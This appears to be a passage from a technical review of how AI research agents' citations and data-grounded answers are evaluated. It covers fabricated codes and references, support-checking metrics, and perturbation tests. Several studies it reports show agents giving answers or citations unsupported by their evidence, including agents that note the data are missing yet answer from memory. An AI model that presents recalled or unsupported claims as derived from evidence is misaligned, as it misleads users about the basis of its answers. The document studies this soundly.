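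Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, measured the difference. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave the right code for 8.8% of HPO terms and 35.6% of GO terms, but the right gene symbol for 95.3% of proteins. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 pairs from each list and tested it on those pairs and on others that were not in the training set:

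| Task | Newly correct, trained pairs | Newly correct, other pairs | Newly wrong, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GO term to code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% |

The model learned most of the GO codes it practised, but this did not help with the others. Only practice on genes carried over to new cases, and new mistakes offset part of that gain. The experiment doesn't fully separate inference from memory. Gene symbols appear about 200 times as often as HPO codes in the biomedical literature, so the original model's training data probably already included many of the "new" gene pairs. The extra training may have made those pairs easier to recall.

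Exposure matters when models recall arbitrary codes. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 18,988 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) and 4,023 from the Gene Ontology (GO). The models linked about 9% of the HPO terms and 17 to 18% of the GO terms to the right code. The best predictors of success were how often the code appears in papers and how often curators have used the term. About 40% of HPO terms are not used to describe any disease in the curated records, and the models gave the right code for only 0.3% of those.

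Benchmark writers can use this to test whether a model looked up a code. If the model gives the correct code for a term that hardly anyone has used, it almost certainly looked it up, because models rarely recall such codes. A correct code for a common term could come from either lookup or recall. The figures come from older models, so anyone using the test should first measure how well the current model recalls codes without tools.

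Newer models still invent codes. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Without a look-up, 19% to 55% of the distinct codes a model produced did not exist, depending on the model and set-up. Counting every occurrence of a code lowers the range to 11% to 19%, because models repeated real codes more often than invented ones.

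Invented SNOMED codes are much easier to spot than invented PubMed numbers. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, calculated from the digits before it. An invented code has about a one in ten chance of ending in the right digit, so simple arithmetic catches most of them without a database lookup. Nearly all the non-existent codes in this experiment failed a format check, usually because the check digit was wrong.

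When software first retrieved five candidate codes for each phrase, GPT-5.2 produced no non-existent codes and the two Claude models produced one each. Codes that exist can still be wrong, and on a combined measure of precision and recall against the answer key, Opus 4.6 fell from 61% without retrieval to 23% with it, perhaps because the right code was often missing from the five candidates. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a rival system, and the answer key was written partly with that system. The accuracy figures are therefore less trustworthy than the existence figures, which depend only on the official list.

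The list of codes changes over time, and around 4% of those that models gave without retrieval were real but retired. Models also mixed in codes from extensions maintained by particular organisations, such as Britain's National Health Service. Anyone looking up a code therefore has to record the edition and date of the list used, and check whether the code is still active.

Some dataset builders now either check the medical codes a model proposes or don't use them. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, looks up each proposed diagnosis code in an official table of 97,584 entries and discards all proposed SNOMED codes. *MTDiag* (2026), a set of diagnostic dialogues, tried using a medical model to assign codes but abandoned the approach because the model invented codes.

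### Fabricated references in published papers

In an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz and a partly overlapping team looked at how many invented references survive an author's own checks and peer review, which experiments with models don't show. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the audit covered 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers published since January 2023 and checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed number. The team classed a reference as fabricated if it failed the automated comparison and the work appeared in no index. If the paper was real but the number was wrong, they called it a reference error.

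Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two, but Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* describes one in which 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

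This audit used a language model to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles. Topaz told 林 (2026), in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem, because even a tiny error rate produces many of them across 97 million references. Human reviewers checked the results, and Topaz put the system's final accuracy at 91%.

The audit probably misses many cases. It skipped references without a PubMed number, and the team estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated but not how many fabrications the audit missed. Zhao and colleagues used their rise-above-baseline method to estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, the archive that the *Lancet* audit also used, were invented by August 2025. The audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At about 39 checked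 references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of checked references, or one twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, because it counts only individual references that failed every search. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues covers more kinds of reference, but it attributes the whole rise in unmatched references to language models, and some of that rise could have other causes. The rise was steeper in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing, which gives their attribution some support. They put the total for 2025 at 146,932 across PubMed Central and three preprint collections. Peer review removed few of these references. Of the unmatched references in 2,241 biology preprints, they found that 85.3% were still in the published versions.

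## Checking that the cited source supports the claim

A look-up can show that a paper exists, but someone still has to read the paper to learn whether it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example from an audit of biomedical research agents. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 remained at about 91%, and it cited PubMed number 34407296. That number resolves to a real paper, but the paper is an eye study unrelated to vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, so only the citation was wrong.

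### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test called Attributable to Identified Sources, which human raters use to judge whether a source on its own supports a claim. The rater puts "According to this source" in front of the claim and decides whether an ordinary reader would accept the resulting sentence. The test doesn't assess whether the source itself is right.

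A claim must make sense on its own before anyone can check it against a source. Suppose a chatbot has been discussing George Harrison's first solo album and writes, "He was 25 years old." The checker must rewrite this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." An encyclopedia paragraph that gives his birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) then supports the claim, even if it doesn't state his age.

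Raters can disagree about how much reasoning to allow. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The source supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes in total only if the rater knows that these three films make up the trilogy.

To test a whole answer, a grader splits it into claims and pairs each claim with the sources cited for it. The grader then fetches the text of those sources, and a person or a judge model decides whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. Some graders add a fourth verdict for a source that contradicts the claim.

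Models often put a single citation at the end of a passage, and the score depends on how many sentences the grader decides it covers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, apply it only to the nearest claim before it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, apply it to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. If a paragraph has four claims and one citation at the end, the first method would count three claims as uncited, while the second would check all four against the source.

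Software can also extract the claims badly. In Jeong's audit, an error left only fragments of a reference in place of about 11% of the claims. The judge marked those citations as unsupported because it had no claim to assess, so Jeong extracted the claims again and reran the check.

The judge needs the source text as well. At first, Imran and Solanky didn't show the judge the paper when they had it rate how well answers were grounded. Every system scored 5 out of 5, and they dropped the measure.

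### Citation recall and citation precision

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) defined two measures for ALCE, an early benchmark that scored citations automatically. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help to support a statement.

Let an answer contain $n$ statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and $m$ citations in total, and let $C_i$ be the set of sources cited for statement $s_i$. Let $\phi(X, s)$ be 1 if the sources in $X$, read together, show that $s$ is true, and 0 if they don't. Then

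$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} \phi(C_i, s_i) & \text{if } s_i \text{ has a citation} \\ 0 & \text{if it has none} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c \in C_i} p_{i,c}$$

A citation $c$ earns $p_{i,c} = 1$ if its statement has $r_i = 1$ and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant when it can't support the statement alone and the remaining citations support the statement without it:

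$$\phi(\{c\}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

Here is an invented answer about the gene VELN2, with five statements and six citations:

| Statement | What the cited papers show | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELN2 encodes a membrane protein. | Paper 1 shows this. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| In the human lung, pericytes express VELN2 more strongly than smooth muscle cells do. | Paper 2 gives the level in pericytes. Paper 3 gives the level in smooth muscle, on the same scale. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
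| VELN2 expression rises in lung fibrosis. | Paper 4 shows this. Paper 5 is about sleep among night-shift nurses. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Blocking VELN2 lowers blood pressure. | Paper 6 only proposes an experiment to test this. | No | 0 of 1 |
| Mice without VELN2 develop normally. | No citation | No | None |

Three of the five statements have full support, so citation recall is 0.60. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is about 0.67.

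The comparison of pericytes with smooth muscle needs evidence from two papers. ALCE handles this correctly because it evaluates a statement's sources together. A grader that checked each paper separately would reject both, and precision would fall to 2/6. Imran and Solanky use a different rule for questions that draw on several sections of one paper. For full credit, the model must quote at least one suitable passage from every required section, and a model that covers two of three sections gets two thirds of the credit.

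ALCE's definitions have some flaws. A paper that supports half of a statement counts as irrelevant if another cited paper supports all of it. A single unsupported detail in a statement sets $r_i$ to 0, so none of the statement's citations get credit. A system can also get nearly perfect scores by copying a retrieved passage and citing it, which is why Gao and colleagues measured correctness and fluency too.

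In 2023, the best systems on ALCE failed to fully support about half of their answers to everyday how and why questions. Systems scored much lower when they added citations to answers they had already written from memory. Researchers still use citation recall to evaluate long research reports, but they now usually exclude sentences that don't need a citation.

When citation recall is low, some of the statements without a supporting citation may still rest on evidence the system had. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source deep research systems, in which several agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. Roughly 31% of these were claims that nothing in the agent's input supported. In the rest, the agent had evidence for the claim but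 cited it incompletely, left the citation out, or relied on notes that had no citation. The split is approximate, because the method that sorted the errors matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. It still suggests that part of the problem is how the agent keeps track of citations, and two changes to how it handled its notes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points.

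### The OpenBioRQ audit

OpenBioRQ is a set of open biomedical research questions that agents try to answer using ten databases, including PubMed. Jeong checked 4,863 citations from three open-weight models, and only about 35, or 0.7%, failed to resolve. An earlier pass had made the rate look more than ten times as high because it counted records as missing when a busy server had refused the look-up.

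A judge, GLM-5.1, then read the title and abstract of each real record and decided whether it supported the claim. Jeong repeated the check with Claude Opus 4.7, which comes from a different family of models:

| Model that cited | Citations judged by GLM-5.1 | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported | Not supported, by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
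| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

One judge classified 15.9% of the citations as citing the wrong paper, and the other classified 10.6% that way. The overall figures mostly reflect DeepSeek-V4, which supplied nearly three quarters of the citations. GLM-5.1 ranked worst even when it was the judge, so bias toward its own answers can't explain the ranking.

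These rates are far lower than those Ahmed and colleagues found when they told models to supply PubMed numbers from memory. Access to a search tool probably explains much of the difference, though the questions and models also differed.

Reading only titles and abstracts could make the wrong-paper rate too high, since the evidence for a claim may appear only in the body of a paper. But the rate was 16.1% in a sample of 149 citations that the judge checked against the full text. The rate depends more on how partial support is treated. When Jeong had a judge recheck 25 partly supported claims under a stricter rule, it rejected 10 of them. Jeong estimates that applying this rule throughout would raise the rate to about 25%.

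The human check was weak. One author, who is not a medical expert, labeled 50 citations from their titles and abstracts without seeing the judges' verdicts. The author labeled 6 as wrong-paper citations, compared with 18 for GLM-5.1 and 11 for Opus 4.7. Kappa between the author and the judges was only 0.29 for GLM-5.1 and 0.51 for Opus 4.7, compared with 0.755 between the two judges on a larger sample. The 50 citations deliberately included many disputed cases, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate.

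Jeong offers two explanations for the gap. The judges may be too strict about borderline support, which would put the true rate below 15.9%. Or a reader without medical training may accept any paper on the right topic, and an expert would reject more of them. The blatant cases are less doubtful, since both judges flagged five of the six citations that the author rejected. The exact rate will be uncertain until experts label a sample.

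A score for the whole answer can hide a bad citation. Of the answers that passed OpenBioRQ's checklist item for grounding despite citing a wrong paper, 73% also cited at least one paper that supported the claim it was cited for. A reader who checked only that paper would trust the wrong citation too.

Jeong also audited reference answers that a language model had written for the benchmark. Almost all of the PubMed IDs in them matched real papers, but about 74% led to papers that did not support the claim. Opus 4.7 gave a similar figure, 72.8%, on a smaller sample. Jeong left the reference answers out of the grading because using them as an answer key would reward models for reproducing wrong citations.

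### Web reports with working links

The same gap appears in reports that cite web pages. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PwC, had 14 models research questions on general topics. For each citation they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. A judge made the decisions on topic and facts. The fact check allowed no partial credit, and a fact that was missing from the page counted as a failure. Four of the models show the pattern:

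| Model | Link works | On topic | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always lead to pages about the right subject, but those pages confirm the facts less than half the time. A source's relevance is therefore weak evidence that it supports the claim.

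The fact-check scores fell when the models searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the pass rate dropped from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues think that models attribute facts to the wrong pages as they gather more material.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. The scoring system compares a claim with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. Reports based on more searching probably contain more such sentences. The rule about citations at the end of a passage could lower the scores further, because it may apply a citation to sentences it was not meant to cover. A human check would help separate these effects from real errors, but the researchers only reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts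 by hand to calibrate the judge.

SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, tested the web sources that models cite for medical answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, notes that models that retrieve documents also had this problem.

Rates for whole responses look worse than rates for single claims, because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. If a response makes ten statements and each has an independent 93% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. SourceCheckup's figure is therefore not directly comparable with Jeong's or with that of Onweller and colleagues.

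### Checking quoted passages

Readers can more easily check whether a source supports a claim when the model quotes the passage it relies on. They don't have to search the whole paper, and software can test whether the quotation is real. Imran and Solanky's ResearchQA checks each quotation by searching for it in the paper's text.

An exact text search would miss many genuine quotations, because software that extracts text from PDF files breaks words across lines, inserts stray spaces and changes quotation marks. Imran and Solanky first remove these differences from both the quotation and the paper. If the two still don't match, they ignore all spaces. They chose not to accept a quotation that is only similar in meaning to a passage in the paper, because an invented quotation on the right topic would pass.

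For questions that require several sections of a paper, this search found between 44% and 82% of a model's quotations, compared with 70% to 85% for all questions. The search takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but it can't show whether a real quotation supports the claim beside it.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the quotations models cite support their claims. They gave 14 models sections from four American clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and 222 questions that GPT-4o mini had written from those guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked the quotations, and a judge then decided whether they supported the claim, without seeing the rest of the guideline.

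| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 often quoted inaccurately or not at all. Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly, but its quotations usually covered only part of the claim. Opus scored lower than GPT-5.4 partly because it wrote longer claims, but it also scored lower on claims of similar length.

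Most of the evidence missing from Opus's quotations was in the guideline sections it had read. When a judge searched those sections, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So whether a grader finds a claim supported can depend on how much of the source it sees. The lower figure applies to a clinician who reads only the quotation, and the higher one to a clinician with time to read the surrounding sections. Telling the models to quote support for every part of a claim helped most of them but didn't eliminate the gap.

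This judge, compared with Jeong's, is better validated against human annotations. On 70 cases, its kappa with two human annotators was 0.86 and 0.81, although both annotators helped write the study.

A grader should report partial support separately from no support. Jeong's judge found full support for 37.4% of citations, and Zhang and colleagues' judge found it for 37.8% of the claims to which Opus attached a real quotation. These results would look nearly the same under a score that only separates full support from everything else. But 15.9% of the citations in Jeong's audit had no support from the cited paper, compared with 2 of the 645 Opus claims with real quotations (0.3%).

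### Claims that go beyond their source

Partial support covers several kinds of overstatement. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 that its quotations didn't fully support:

- In 347 cases, the claim added something that was not in the quotation.
- In 40, it made a recommendation stronger, for example by turning "should" into "must".
- In 9, it widened the group of people concerned, for example from patients with diabetes to all patients.
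- In 5, it turned an association into a cause.

One claim was that a patient should be counseled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. If a grader splits this into smaller claims, only the starting week is marked unsupported, and the reader can see which part to look up. Splitting doesn't help when a claim presents an association as a cause, because the error is in a single verb. The grader then has to compare the claim's wording with what the study did.

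A model can also cite a proposal as if it were a demonstration. Engineering papers often report laboratory bench tests of a device and then suggest uses for it. If a paper suggests that a new fiber sensor could monitor patients' breathing, and a model cites it for the claim that the sensor does so, the paper will contain most of the claim's words, so a judge that looks for matching content can easily accept the citation.

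*From Papers to Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a database built from 13,689 papers on flexible fiber sensors. For each device, the database records separately what system the researchers demonstrated, what uses they proposed, where they tested it, and whether anyone has deployed it. In the accompanying benchmark, 80 of the 300 questions test whether a model can tell a demonstrated system from a proposed or unsupported one.

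A judge scored how well the citations supported the answers across all 300 questions and ten models. The average score was 57.9% with web search and 86.1% with the database. But models that received the full text of the right paper scored 82.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from finding the right paper rather than from the separate entries. A grader without such a database could simply ask the judge whether the source tested the claim, proposed it, or repeated it from another work.

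### Weak, outdated and retracted studies

A source can fully support a claim and still be weak evidence for it. If a paper measured VELN2 in lungs from three donors and concluded that pericytes express it most strongly, it supports the claim "pericytes express VELN2 most strongly in the human lung" under the According-to test, even if three donors are too few for a reliable conclusion. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their definition and recommended measuring it separately.

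*When fluency outpaces provenance* makes the same distinction for health information. After confirming that a source exists and supports the claim, a reader still has to judge whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. That depends on the study's design, how current it is, which population it covers and the authority of the institution behind it. A trial in healthy young men may support a sentence about a drug's effect and still be a poor basis for deciding whether a pregnant patient should take it.

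Even reputable sources can be out of date. Of the four guidelines that Zhang and colleagues used, one dates from 2019 and the others from 2025 and 2026. If a model accurately quoted advice from the 2019 guideline that a later one has changed, their test would still count the claim as fully supported. They warn that a fully supported claim may not be clinically correct, complete or safe.

A retracted paper usually keeps its PubMed number and text, so a citation to it can pass both the existence check and the support check. PubMed labels retracted articles, and software can look for that label. The software should check on the day of grading, because a journal may have retracted the paper after the model's training ended.

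Graders should record these facts alongside the support verdict rather than combining them in one score, because a low score wouldn't show whether the model misread a strong study or correctly reported a weak one. A misread study calls for a different citation or claim, whereas a weak study may only need a more careful sentence, such as "in lungs from three donors, pericytes expressed VELN2 most strongly".

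The support test covers only the sources the model cited, so a claim that rests on one strong trial gets full marks even if three larger trials found the opposite. To catch this, a grader has to search for studies that the answer left out.

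## Testing whether the answer changes when the data change

An answer can be specific and cite real papers that support it without depending at all on the data the agent received. Even a correct figure, like the mean in answer E, doesn't show that the agent would have named a different cell type if the data had supported one. Testing that requires changing the file and running the agent again.

### Why one run is not enough

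Zhang and Li prove that a grader can't tell from a single run on the original data whether an agent's answer depends on the data. Suppose two agents both open the lung file, average VELN2 expression for each cell type and answer "pericytes". The first will name whichever cell type has the highest average, while the second will name pericytes whatever the averages are. On the original file, their code, output and answer are identical, so any grader that sees only this run must give them the same score. Their answers differ only on a file in which another cell type has the highest average.

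The proof applies even to a grader that reads every step. It shows that the second kind of agent is possible, but only an experiment can show how common it is. A single run can sometimes show that the file didn't influence the answer, as when the agent never opens it.

### Null, withdrawal and flip versions

For each question, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic, meaning a calculation on the data whose result decides the answer, and registered it in advance. For VELN2, it would be the mean expression in each cell type. They then made three edited versions of every dataset:

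- The null version keeps the evidence. It shuffles the order of the cells and genes and renames the cell barcodes and donors.
- The withdrawal removes the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question or the group of cells needed for a comparison.
- The flip makes the data support a different answer, for example by swapping the values of two genes or removing many cells of the most common type.

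Zhang and Li recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had the intended effect, so they knew the right response to each version. They also ran every file, including the originals, through one program that removes traces of the editing or of the original data. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file. Single-cell files also contain precomputed summaries that would otherwise still show the original evidence.

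The same agent then answers the same question on each version, starting fresh every time. Let $a(E)$ be its answer on the original data $E$, and let $E_w$ and $E_f$ be the withdrawal and the flip. Let $c^\star$ be the answer key and $c'$ the answer that the flipped data support. Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is

$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\big[\,a(E) = c^\star \;\text{ and }\; \big(a(E_w) \neq a(E) \text{ or } \text{flag}(E_w)\big) \;\text{ and }\; a(E_f) = c'\,\big]$$

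where $\text{flag}(E_w)$ means that the agent states that the withdrawn data do not support an answer. A stricter variant requires this statement and gives no credit for merely changing the answer. The null version doesn't enter the formula. It serves as a check that irrelevant edits leave answers alone.

### The deleted gene, run by run

The tendon question from the first section shows how the scoring works. Its four options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The reference statistic is a gene's mean expression in endothelial cells minus its mean in all other cells. PECAM1 has the largest difference in the original file. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1, and the flip swaps its expression values with those of PAX7 in every cell.

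All 16 runs on this question gave PECAM1 on the original data and on the null version. They differed on the other two:

| Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1, with a statement that the data don't support an answer | PAX7 | Derived |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 of 3 runs) | PECAM1, with "partial support" | PAX7 | Eliminated |
| All other agents and the third GPT-5.6-Terra run (11 runs) | PECAM1, with "partial support" | PECAM1 | Recalled |

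Accuracy is 16 out of 16 and EGA is 3 out of 16. Claude Opus 5.5, in the last row, wrote that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list and then chose it, which Zhang and Li call noticing without acting. Under the benchmark's scoring, all 16 runs got full marks after the deletion. After the swap, the 11 runs that ignored the new evidence got full marks and the five that followed it got zero.

The pattern names describe behaviour, which may not match the reasoning behind an answer. "Eliminated" is the most debatable one. An agent that measures the other three genes, finds that none of them marks endothelial cells and so chooses the fourth has used the data, but this counts as a failure under EGA. EGA therefore somewhat understates how often the data contributed to an answer.

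### What the agents did

The study used 18 BAISBench questions from 13 published single-cell studies, leaving out the four questions with unsupported answer keys. It ran three Claude models in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and two GPT models in Codex CLI (OpenAI's coding agent) three times on each version. It also ran Biomni, a biomedical agent, once with Claude Sonnet 5. None of the agents had web access.

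| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit after withdrawal | Follows flip | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni | 100% | not run | 72% | 67% | 39% |

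On average, the Claude agents scored 95% with the data and 83% without it, a difference of only 12 percentage points. Removing the background description of the study lowered the no-data score only to 78%, so most of what the agents knew came from the question itself. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5 scored 53% without data on BAISBench questions. The newer models may know more, or the answers to these 18 questions may be easier to recall than most.

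After null edits, the Claude agents gave the same answer in 98% of pairs, as often as two runs on the unedited file agreed. The changes after a withdrawal or a flip are therefore responses to the evidence, not random variation.

After a withdrawal, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In only 35% of these runs, they stated that the question could not be answered from the data, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. After a flip, they switched to the newly supported answer in 61% of runs and kept the original in 30%.

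Their average EGA was 41%. Fewer than half of their correct runs fit the derived pattern, about one in five fit the eliminated pattern, and about one in five fit the recalled pattern. Most of the rest reacted to a withdrawal but kept the original answer after a flip. Under the strict variant, the scores of all agents, including the GPT models and Biomni, fall to between 17% and 28%.

The agents also rank differently on EGA than on accuracy. Haiku is the least accurate but has the highest EGA, while Sonnet and GPT-5.6-Sol answered every original question correctly but have the lowest. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.54 (−1 means opposite orders and 1 means identical ones), which is not statistically significant with only six agents. Part of Haiku's lead also comes from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that evidence was missing, so these results do not establish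 that weaker models are better grounded.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent may fail to change its answer when the data are flipped because it analyses the data badly or because it already had an answer before the analysis. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions that name genes and replaced every gene symbol in the questions, options and files with a meaningless code, such as G21386. They left the numbers in the files unchanged.

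| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows flip | 58% | 93% |
| Credit after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

When codes replaced the gene names, so that the agents couldn't recognise the genes, they followed 93% of flips, so they could evidently do the analysis. The GPT models improved in the same way. Credit after a withdrawal fell less, because the agents could still choose an answer by elimination. One agent explained that "G21386 is not in the dataset, so C was chosen by elimination".

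A study's description can identify it, as names can. The models still answered one of the ten questions without data in 80% of runs because they recognised the study from its description. Leaving that question out hardly changes the result.

Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, used the same technique on a task with no answer key. Claude received a table of 100 genes for each of four cancers and was asked to rank the 20 best drug targets using only the numbers supplied. For colorectal cancer, Claude ranked KRAS fifth when codes replaced the gene names. When the names were visible, it ranked KRAS first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability", which was not in the table. On average, 16% of the top 20 changed, a figure that includes any variation between runs of the same prompt. The changes were largest for glioblastoma, where the numbers separated the genes least clearly. Cuccarese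 warns that numbers can also reveal a gene's identity. For example, a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer all but identifies KRAS.

The list produced with names visible isn't necessarily worse. Both lists contained the same number of approved drug targets, and Cuccarese points out that knowing KRAS is druggable might improve a recommendation. Hiding the names measures how much outside knowledge influenced the ranking, but users still have to decide whether they want that influence.

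Hiding names can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to recall. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), models that predicted numbers from five examples had an R² about 0.30 higher with real variable names than with anonymous ones. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing names can make the right answer impossible to identify and sometimes raises scores at random. Zhang and Li's results mostly avoid this problem, because hiding names lowered accuracy with the data by only 3 points. A benchmark that hides names should also report accuracy with the data both with and without the names.

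### Synthetic problems with little to recall

GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of statistical genetics problems, uses artificial data, so models have no published finding to remember. Zhang and Li chose four of its problems because they could calculate exactly how editing the data would change the true answer. In one problem, swapping the patient and control samples reverses the sign of the difference between them.

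On the original data, Opus passed only 42% of runs, Sonnet 17% and Haiku none. Pass rates this low would change little after a flip, whether or not the agents' answers changed with the data. Zhang and Li instead applied the same change to each agent's original answer and compared the result with its answer on the flipped data, a measure they call transform consistency. On the patient and control problem, the swap changed the true difference from 2.40 to −2.40, and Opus's estimate changed from 1.87 to −1.87. The estimate changed exactly as it should have, but Opus failed both times because its estimate was outside the permitted range.

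The Claude agents' answers changed as they should in 53% of cases. Two runs on the same unedited data agreed in only 47%, so the agents responded to flips about as consistently as could be expected given how much their estimates varied between runs. The agents had little to recall, so the quality of their analysis seems to have limited them most, though four problems are too few to establish this firmly.

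### Scores that favour ignoring the data

Zhang and Li also tested whether graders reward an agent for following a flip. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a run that followed the flip would outscore one that didn't, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means the grader always scored the run that followed the flip higher, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

| Grader | AUC after a flip |
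|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol as judge | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, told that matching the key is not enough | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told the same | 0.73 |

The benchmark's score of 0.11 is nearly inevitable, because it checks for an exact match with a key that the flip has made wrong. The judges had the original key as well as a shortened record of each run, including any statement that evidence was missing, and their grades mostly followed the key. Relying on the key was reasonable, since nobody had told them that the files had been edited. But it means a high score from such a judge is weak evidence that the agent used its data.

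A different instruction fixed much of this. It told the judges to give an answer a low score if the agent's own analysis didn't support it, even if it matched the key. In one case, researchers had removed all samples of deep tooth decay from a dataset. Three agents noted that the samples were missing but still gave the expected answer from general knowledge. The Opus judge gave each of them 7 out of 10 under the standard instruction and 3 under the new one, so it still gave some credit to answers without evidence.

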